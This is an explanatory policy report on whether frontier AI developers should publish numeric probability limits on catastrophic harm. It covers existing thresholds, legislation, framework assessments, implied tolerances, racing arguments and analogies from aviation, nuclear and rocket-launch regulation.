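# Should frontier AI have explicit numeric risk tolerances?

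## What is a numeric risk tolerance, and does any AI developer have one?

A numeric risk tolerance is a stated upper limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period, for example "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more". An activity that exceeds the limit has to stop or change. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such limits for decades. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, should have them too. A frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and some researchers worry that a future one could escape human control. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accept some chance of these outcomes whenever they train or release a model,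 but so far they have described how large a chance they accept only in words, not in numbers.

### The parts of a tolerance

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts this definition and describes a risk threshold, its term for a tolerance, as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. To apply a tolerance, someone has to judge how probable and how severe the harm is in the case at hand, then compare that estimate with the limit.

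A complete tolerance needs five parts, and the example above has four of them. The harm is death, though a tolerance could instead cover injuries, money lost or an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The size is 1,000 deaths or more, the probability is 1 in 10,000 and the period is a year. The missing part is whose actions count. A full version might read: "All the models that developer A has trained or released must together carry less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more."

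Changing the period changes the number even though the risk stays the same. If the chance is *p* in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the limit looks like this:

| Period | Equivalent limit |
|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 120,000 |
| One year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten years | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A hundred years | about 1 in 100 |

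The meaning of a risk tolerance also depends on whether it applies to each model, each developer or all developers combined. A developer that releases four equally risky models a year and wants to keep its total annual risk within 1 in 10,000 can allow each model only about 1 in 40,000. If five developers each reach an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a combined risk of roughly 1 in 2,000 per year.

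Whoever sets a risk tolerance must also decide whether to count all the risk or only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that one developer's action adds to what would exist without it. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of releasing another may be close to zero while the total stays high. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models. They warn that when the baseline keeps moving, risk across the industry can rise without anyone noticing.

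Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In the example, it is 0.1 deaths per year (1,000 deaths times 1 in 10,000). A 1 in 10 million chance of killing a million people has the same expected harm, but many people would still regard it as worse, or at least as different. A single figure for expected harm can't express that preference, but a set of limits can, such as 1 in 10,000 for a thousand deaths and 1 in 100 million for a million. Koessler and colleagues find that tolerances with several pairs of probability and harm seem to be much more common than tolerances with one.

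Koessler and colleagues cite two established limits that give a sense of scale. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about 1 in 114,000 per year of continuous flight (8,760 hours). In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year for a plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 is not directly comparable to the same fraction in the AI example, because it concerns the death of one person rather than a disaster that kills a thousand.

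### Risk, capability and compute

Most of the numbers already in AI policy are not risk tolerances. Some are compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins. But it is a crude measure of danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less compute. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

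A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says further safeguards are needed. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Some capability thresholds contain figures. OpenAI has one for AI that improves AI, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That figure describes the speed of research and doesn't measure how likely people are to be harmed.

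A numeric tolerance would address that directly. In Koessler and colleagues' template, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. It argues for capability thresholds because evaluators can test what a model is able to do, whereas there is no historical record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and the failures may be of new kinds. However, risk can change while a model's capabilities stay the same. The model becomes more dangerous if more people want to misuse it, and less dangerous if hospitals and power grids improve their defences. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that capability thresholds often neglect the threat landscape around the model.

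### What governments ask for

In the first international agreement on the matter, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by estimates of risk, such as probabilities, or by model capabilities, safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. Developers have mostly kept the promise by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most developers defined their thresholds by model capabilities.

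Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, summarises Measure 4.1 of the Code in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each risk they identify, justify them, and add safety margins for uncertainty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they cannot adjust the level just before a release. Under the Code, the thresholds should also be based on model capabilities.

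Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Code allows risk estimates in numbers, words or a mixture, so "measurable" here does not mean "numeric probability". A developer may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, rate a risk "moderate" or "critical", or use a risk matrix, a grid that pairs a likelihood category such as "unlikely" with a severity category such as "high".

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's newer SB 315 all define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition gives numbers for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds, which may be tiered, they use to judge whether a model's capabilities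 could pose such a risk. None of these provisions, in Europe or the United States, requires a probability or sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed.

### What developers have written

The most detailed check of the frameworks is from the research organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

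Four of the criteria concern how a developer sets its risk tolerance: whether it states one, at least in words, for each type of risk; whether it expresses the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability; whether it sought guidance from regulators or the public; and whether it justifies any departure from the norms of other industries. Almost every developer scored below 10% on the four combined, and the highest scores were Meta's 22%, OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%.

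The developers did reasonably well only on putting a tolerance into words. Eight of the 12 scored 25% or more on this, and Meta reached 75% because it lists the outcomes it means to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. No developer scored above 10% on the criterion of severity times probability. OpenAI scored 10% for putting rough figures on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses), but it gave no probability for such harm. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", but Stelling and colleagues could not see that it connects to any particular scenario of harm. Elsewhere, the frameworks typically refer to "meaningful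 uplift", meaning extra help to someone trying to do harm, without indicating how much help is meaningful.

Stelling and colleagues took the practice of older industries as their ideal, so a low score shows how far a framework is from that ideal but doesn't show whether the ideal suits AI. They also read only the frameworks, so they would have missed any numeric risk tolerance that a company keeps private, though outsiders couldn't hold the company to a number they hadn't seen.

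One earlier assessment seems to contradict them. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a score table from July 2025, gave xAI 50% for a fully quantitative tolerance and gave the other four developers in the table nothing. xAI issued a new framework the following month. It covers events that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which quantifies the harm but not its probability.

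The newest edition of the institute's index, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Four of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have no published framework at all. The other five have updated theirs or added new documents, some of them as recently as April 2026, and Future of Life Institute still finds their thresholds "rarely quantitative". Its record of their wording shows where the numbers stop:

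| Developer | How severe a harm | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capabilities that could "meaningfully increase" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" or "significant" harm, no figures | Capability levels that signal a risk |
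| Meta | Described outcomes for each type of risk | Whether the model could "substantially contribute" to them |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |

Anthropic's figures come from the document it wrote to comply with the new laws. Its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for far worse events, such as threats to human existence, and attaches no figure to them. xAI also caps its models' scores on certain benchmarks, but those scores don't measure the probability of harm. As of 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, none of the nine companies had published a probability limit. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

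### The question in dispute

Informed people disagree about whether developers should follow that advice and state numbers at all. Stelling and colleagues want explicit tolerances so that outsiders can examine how much risk a developer accepts and notice if it later accepts more. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in them if someone finds a robust way to estimate the risks. Koessler and colleagues think companies should start experimenting now, but only with risk-informed decisions, in which the estimate is one input among several, and not with risk-based decisions, which depend only on how the estimate compares with the limit.

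Sceptics doubt that anyone could check such a number, and expect developers under commercial pressure to adjust their estimates to fit it. A more practical worry is that a written tolerance would become evidence against the company in court. Some critics object on moral grounds that publishing an "acceptable" chance of human extinction would make taking that risk look legitimate, and others that no figure, however small, can replace the consent of the people at risk.

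Those who reject numeric tolerances do not agree on a replacement. Some favour a zero-tolerance rule, which forbids an activity if it carries any risk of a named harm. Others would use only a verbal likelihood scale, with ordered terms such as "low" and "very low", as Anthropic does for some of its risks. Others would set a numeric limit on a measurable quantity rather than on risk, as governments did for global temperature.

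## Does a developer that states no number still have a tolerance?

None of the frontier developers has published a limit on the probability of catastrophe. One argument for doing so is that they already have such a limit and just haven't written it down:

1. Every release of a frontier model carries some risk of severe harm.
2. A developer that knows about the risk and releases the model anyway accepts that risk.
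3. The most risk a developer would accept is its tolerance, whether or not anyone has stated it.
4. So every developer has a tolerance, and can choose only whether to state it.

An implied tolerance is the level of risk that someone accepts by deciding to proceed. Koessler and colleagues write that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. A company that releases a system might, for instance, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Choosing an acceptable level requires hard judgements, such as how much to value future generations, but companies already make those judgements implicitly with each release. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and see it as a reason to start the discussion early.

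The idea is older than frontier AI. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called decisions about acceptable risk an essential step in managing technology. The book *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1981) treats these decisions as choices between options, in which people accept an option with all its costs and benefits, never a level of risk by itself. A patient might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an operation that cures a serious illness, but refuse the same chance for a cosmetic one. In a paper also titled *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that anyone judging a technology's risks should also consider its benefits and the views of the people exposed.

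This supports the claim that a developer can't avoid the question by staying silent, because releasing a model is an option that carries risk. But it complicates the claim that each developer has one tolerance, because the risk worth accepting changes with the benefits and the alternatives.

### What a decision to proceed reveals

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a harm *H* if it leads to catastrophe, both in the same units and both compared with holding the model back. If the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, the expected value of releasing is:

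(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

This is zero or more as long as *p* is no higher than the break-even probability, *p\**:

*p\** = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, for example, *p\** is 1 in 100.

Outsiders can rarely observe *B* or *H*, but they can see whether the developer went ahead, and sometimes they know its risk estimate. If the developer weighs benefits and harms in this way and proceeds at an estimate of *p*, its *p\** must be at least *p*, but could be far higher. A company that releases a model at an estimated risk of 0.01% might also have released it at 1%, or at 30%. If the developer refuses at *p*, its *p\** is at most *p*. To find the tolerance, an outsider would need to see the developer proceed at one level of risk and refuse at a slightly higher one, with the same benefits at stake.

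In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, considers the Trinity test of 1945. Before the test, some physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Saunders isn't sure what chance of ending life on Earth would have been too high, but he thinks 1 in 1,000 probably was. He therefore gives an upper limit on his tolerance for that decision without stating the exact level.

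By the same formula, proceeding at a risk of *p* makes sense only if the benefit *B* is at least *p*/(1 − *p*) times the harm *H*. That is a ninth of the harm at 10% and a third at 25%. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, and only lives count, someone who proceeds at 10% must expect a benefit equivalent to saving nearly 900 million lives.

Many people would want more than break-even. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs wouldn't justify a serious risk to others, but that benefits ten times as large might, if the person deciding is confident that they aren't wrong by a factor of ten. If the benefits must be ten times the costs, the highest acceptable probability becomes *B*/(*B* + 10*H*). Where the harm is nine times the benefit, this lowers the limit from 10% to about 1.1%. Two developers who agree on every benefit and harm could therefore have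 very different tolerances because they require different margins.

### What people inside the laboratories have said

Several people at frontier laboratories have publicly given a probability of catastrophe, and critics treat these figures as evidence of what the companies are willing to risk. One example is *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence. The page cites a figure of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and describes Anthropic as a company that, by his own admission, "chooses to endanger the lives of billions". Whether the critics' inference holds depends on what each speaker was estimating.

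| Speaker and date | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills "all humans" | More than 10% | "Within the next decade" |
| Neel Nanda, September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | "This will go wrong" | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, October 2023 | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% | None reported |
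| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None reported |

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post, which Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, but gave the figure of "more than 10%" as his personal view. He considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. The article's headline omits "more than", and the summary beneath it adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post.

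Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. He called it "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

Amodei has described a different event each time. Fortune (2023) reported the earliest figure, which he gave when asked whether he was an optimist or pessimist about AI. He gave the wider range in an interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast (*Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, 2023), and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* quotes his wording. That range refers to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which could leave many people alive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction.

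In 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave the 25% figure for things going "really, really badly" and 75% for things going "really, really well". Those figures leave no room for outcomes in between, which suggests he was speaking roughly.

These differences are easy to miss when the numbers appear together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure with Amodei's 25%, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction, and Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%.

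None of the figures is an estimate of the risk from one developer's release. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every company over ten years. A 10% chance over a decade is just over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, but Hubinger presumably wouldn't spread it evenly, since he rates today's models as low-risk. His figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic accepted a 10% chance of extinction, or even a 1% chance, when it released its latest model.

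### Foreseeing a risk and accepting it

A forecast doesn't show what the forecaster will tolerate. A historian can put the chance of a war at 20% without being willing to run that risk. To accept a risk, a person has to know about it, be able to avoid or reduce it, and go ahead anyway.

Hinton doesn't run an AI company, so his estimate is only a forecast. Nanda works for one, but his words suggest he finds the risk he foresees unacceptable. Unlike them, Amodei can decide what Anthropic builds, though not what its rivals build.

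Musk, who also runs a laboratory, has come closer to saying that he accepts the risk. In July 2025, after his company xAI released Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well. Axios quotes him as having "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He didn't say how large a chance of a bad outcome he had reconciled himself to.

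A developer can accept some risk of a catastrophe without intending one, so it can't show that it has no tolerance by pointing to its intentions. No aircraft manufacturer intends a crash, and regulators still limit how probable a catastrophic failure may be.

### When rivals would create the risk anyway

A developer's marginal risk can even be negative, if it believes that less careful rivals would set the pace without it.

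Suppose a developer thinks there is a 12% chance of catastrophe over the next decade if it stays out of the race. It expects that taking part would lower the chance to 10%, because its safety work would influence the rest of the industry. Its marginal risk is then minus 2 percentage points. Even a developer that refused to add any risk could go ahead, so we can't infer from its decision how much risk it would accept in exchange for profit or scientific progress.

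Now suppose the chance of catastrophe without this developer is only 9%. Going ahead adds 1 percentage point and shows that the developer is willing to add that much risk. The total is 10% in both cases, so someone who knows only the total can't tell which kind of decision the developer has made.

Coxon believes that Anthropic reasons this way. According to Maxwell, Coxon said the company understands what superintelligence could do but keeps racing because it fears that others would be less responsible. Saunders defines a race by the same justification, in which an action that would otherwise be bad for everyone else seems right because it is better for the world that "I win". He thinks some Western laboratories would be more responsible than others, but that how much more is uncertain and could change. A developer could therefore easily misjudge the difference between 12% and 9% in the example,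 and it has an obvious interest in the higher figure. Saunders says a racing developer should write down in advance when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals really are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation.

Several developers could each conclude that they add little or nothing to a 10% risk, even though it would fall close to zero if they all stopped. Together they would be running a risk that none of them counts as its own. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies' risk estimates account for the systems they expect rivals to build, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

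Critics reply that the calculation leaves out some options. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a company that feels forced to continue should be begging world leaders to end the race. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is purely one of coordination, and that someone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". If slowing down or seeking an agreement would be safer than both racing and dropping out, a developer that races anyway accepts more risk than its comparison of those two options suggests.

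A developer that believes rivals would go ahead anyway still has a risk tolerance, but it applies to the risk the developer thinks it adds. By going ahead, the developer shows it is willing to run that added risk, which may be much less than the risk the public faces.

### When there is no definite probability

Many people have no particular probability of catastrophe in mind. They may give one when an interviewer asks, give a different one a week later, and never use either to make a decision. According to Axios, a figure of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside a laboratory. Hubinger and Nanda gave only a minimum, and Amodei gave a range in October 2023.

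A developer's implied tolerance is harder to infer when its risk estimate is a range. Suppose a developer believes the risk of a release is somewhere between 1% and 20%, can't narrow it further, and goes ahead. It may be willing to proceed as long as the risk could be as low as 1%, or it may have been willing to proceed even if it knew the risk was 20%. The decision fits both, so it establishes only that the tolerance is at least 1%. If the range started at zero, the decision wouldn't establish any minimum above zero.

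Some developers may not have formed even a range. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Such a company follows a rule like "release the model if it fails our tests for dangerous capabilities". It may never have compared a risk estimate with a limit, and there may be no answer to how much risk it would accept. Independent experts could estimate the risk that the rule allows, whether or not anyone could check their estimate. Their figure would describe the effect of the company's policy, not a level of risk the company knowingly chose.

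A developer might therefore have no numeric tolerance at all, stated or unstated. This is hardly reassuring, because the company would still be exposing people to a risk without having asked how large it was.

### When decisions do not fit together

A developer's decisions may also be inconsistent. Suppose it expects the same benefits from two models, but releases one with an estimated risk of 2% and holds back the other, which has an estimated risk of 1%. The release implies a tolerance of at least 2% and holding back the other model implies a tolerance of at most 1%, so no single number fits both decisions.

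This could happen because different teams handle different risks, or because leadership changes. Koessler and colleagues note that a company that sets capability thresholds without reference to risk may allow more danger from one capability, such as autonomy, than from another, such as persuasion. A common numeric limit would help, but they concede that a company could get the same consistency without one by estimating its risks and spending its safety budget accordingly.

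People within a company may disagree too. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", the level for systems that could endanger humanity as a whole. When staff discussed the draft, a senior executive in effect asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models rated "High" or "Critical" unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company adopted it. The chief executive could still overrule the internal safety group on whether a model was safe enough. Saunders's group and the senior executive apparently had different tolerances, and OpenAI's tolerance depended on whose view prevailed.

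Governments that do state numbers aren't consistent with one another either, though the numbers make their differences easier to see. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

### From an implied tolerance to a published one

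The implied-tolerance argument is strongest against a developer that says nothing about acceptable risk and lets people assume it accepts none. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning, as The Jerusalem Post reported it, gave no number, but a company that believes it and keeps building more advanced AI must accept some risk of catastrophe, unless it thinks its own work adds none.

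But the company's past decisions set only a minimum for the number it publishes, so the argument can't establish what that number should be. A developer that has never knowingly taken a risk above 0.01% could announce a tolerance of 1% without contradicting its past decisions. It would then be allowing itself to take a hundred times as much risk as before.

Even if a developer has a tolerance, it doesn't follow that it should publish a number. Someone buying a house usually has a highest price in mind, and has good reason not to tell the seller. Publishing a tolerance could change how a developer estimates its risks and how courts and the public treat the developer. Whether publishing is wise depends on those effects and on what regulators, rivals and the people at risk could do with the number.

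## What would published numbers make possible?

Supporters of numeric tolerances expect three gains from publishing them. Outsiders could see how much risk a developer accepts and dispute that level. They could hold the developer to a limit it chose before it knew its results. They could also compare and add up risks from different sources. Some of these gains come from the risk estimates that a tolerance requires, not from the limit itself.

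### Arguing with a figure

OpenAI's original safety framework, from 2023, had a threshold for models that give "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) relays the criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what this means. One might count raising a terrorist group's chance of success from 1% to 2% as meaningful, while another might require a rise to 20%. Neither could prove that OpenAI had misapplied the threshold. The UK government has recommended thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".

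Anthropic has run into this difficulty with its own wording. One of its thresholds applies to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "many models already" give such help if the wording is taken literally. Anthropic still judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold, because it thinks the literal reading misses the risks the policy is about. It expects to revise the wording. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but an outsider who disagrees can point only to the wording, which Anthropic has already said it doesn't take literally.

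A number would give critics something more definite to dispute. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by researchers at SaferAI, describes a conversation they have often had about whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough. One person says they aren't, because an attack that kills more than a million people is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. When the first asks whether 5% is acceptable, the second says it is, because nobody could get it much lower and holding the technology back is at least as risky.

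A published risk estimate lets people dispute whether the number is right separately from whether the risk is acceptable. If a developer puts the risk at 5%, a biosecurity expert might think the true chance is 20%, while someone with no technical knowledge might accept the estimate and still think the risk is far too high. When a developer publishes only a capability threshold and a list of safeguards, critics can't tell how large it thinks the risk is or how much risk it considers acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, which companies now decide by default.

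Developers would also need to publish the reasoning behind their figures. If a developer announces that a risk is below 0.1% without giving reasons, outsiders can disagree but can't find the mistake. The SaferAI researchers expect publication to improve the reasoning as well. They write that the first probability estimates in nuclear power were poor, but that producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, take criticism and refine the work with regulators. That improvement came from publishing estimates and methods, and might have happened without any limit on the risk.

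### Deciding before the result is known

A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model's risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think a tolerance can prevent this, because the company must choose it in advance. Suppose a developer estimates that a new model carries a 0.8% annual risk of a certain disaster. With no stated limit, it can argue that the benefits justify 0.8%, and a year later that 1.2% is only slightly worse. If it had already published a limit of 0.5%, it would have to strengthen its safeguards, hold the model back or raise the limit in public.

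Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards fall further behind.

Commercial rocket launches show how a limit can restrain decisions without always stopping them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, limits the expected casualties from each one, meaning the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured per launch if it were repeated many times. Before 2016, the limit for falling debris was 30 in a million. For SpaceX's first mission under NASA's space station programme, in 2010, the estimate was 47 in a million for launch and reentry combined. For the second, in 2012, the Air Force estimated between 98 and 121 in a million for the launch alone. The FAA waived its limits for both missions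 and explained why in its proposal to change them (Federal Register, 2014). A major reason for the 2012 launch waiver was that the lowest estimate fell within the limit of 100 in a million that the Air Force had since adopted for its own launches.

The written limit therefore didn't prevent the launches, but anyone can look up how far each one exceeded it and the reason the FAA gave. Frequent waivers also have a drawback. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA's final rule, reports a complaint from the rocket company Blue Origin that companies can't know the real limit if the written one differs from actual practice. An AI developer that set its own tolerance would also be granting its own waivers, so it would need to say in advance who could approve an exception, and to publish each one.

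Developers can also commit themselves in advance without using probabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI judged that its model GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, so it added safeguards and restricted access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced the same month, completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no action under the policy. Anterola and colleagues use this contrast to show the value of setting a threshold beforehand. OpenAI's threshold described a capability in words, but OpenAI gave no figure for the risk that remained after it added the safeguards, so outsiders couldn't judge whether they were strong enough.

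### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose a way to work out how strong safeguards must be. It has three parts:

1. The developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a tolerance.
2. The developer chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. The paper calls this a key risk indicator.
3. The developer chooses a measurable sign of protection, such as how hard the model is to steal. This is a key control indicator.

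The tolerance and the level of danger, once the developer has fixed them, determine the minimum protection. A risk model connects the three by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating how likely each step is. Some of the estimates could come from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. The experts might judge which hacking task an AI model would have to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points.

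*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect it at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but it might go as follows. Experts judge that if criminals stole a model with that score, they would have a 20% chance of causing the damage within a year. The annual chance of theft must then be below 5%, since 5% of 20% is 1%. If security level 2 leaves a 15% chance of theft and level 3 leaves 4%, the resulting risks are 3% and 0.8%, so level 3 is the minimum.

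A more capable model would need more protection. If thieves with the new model had a 50% chance of causing the damage, level 3 would leave a 2% risk, which is twice the tolerance. The developer would have to cut the chance of theft to 2% or stop work until it could. If the tolerance were 5% per year instead, level 2 would have been enough for the first model.

The developer can also start from its security and work out how capable a model the tolerance allows. If level 3 is the best security available, the 1% tolerance allows only models that would give thieves at most a 25% chance of causing the damage. Campos and colleagues expect developers will usually do this for the gravest risks, because they have few safeguards against them and can mainly control how capable their models are.

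The example also shows why a tolerance might outlast the tests that developers use to apply it. The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. A developer would have to find a harder test but could keep the 1% limit. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator that sets a tolerance doesn't have to prescribe specific safeguards that may soon be out of date, and gives companies a reason to look for cheaper and better ones. However, the regulator then needs the expertise to check each company's estimates.

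That check would be difficult here. The 20% and the 4% matter as much as the tolerance, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between a test score and real harm are still hard to establish.

### Adding up the risk and dividing it

The same arithmetic works across a whole industry. Suppose ten developers each keep their risk of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per year. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe within ten years is:

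1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(10 × 10) ≈ 1%

A government that wanted to hold the whole industry to a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year could allow each of ten developers only about 1 in 100,000. If each developer describes its risk as "low", nobody can calculate whether the total is low or high. Caputo and colleagues argue for common standards on this basis, since society accepts the combined risk from all the companies.

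The developers' risks may not be independent, because a single technique for bypassing safeguards could work on several companies' models. This would make the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than the formula suggests, though several might then happen at once. The chance could be at most the simple sum, 100 times 1 in 10,000, or 1%, excluding any harm that several companies' models contribute to together and that none of the companies has counted.

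The US launch rule shows how separate risk limits can be combined. Until 2016, a rocket could cause up to 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, another 30 from toxic gas and another 30 from a distant blast wave, which can injure people by shattering windows. A rocket with 30 from each hazard, or 90 in total, could launch, while a much safer one with 31 from debris and none from the other two could not. The FAA replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million on the total from all three hazards.

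To add the hazards together, the FAA needed a common unit. It counts any injury rated "serious" or worse on a medical scale, whether the cause is metal, gas or glass. It also needed consistent assumptions. A cautious analyst would place people indoors when estimating injuries from glass and outdoors when estimating injuries from gas, but the same person can't be in both places at once. The FAA had considered a single total years earlier and rejected it, partly for these reasons and partly because it had no historical data to justify a higher figure. By 2014 it could cite more than 5,000 Air Force launches.

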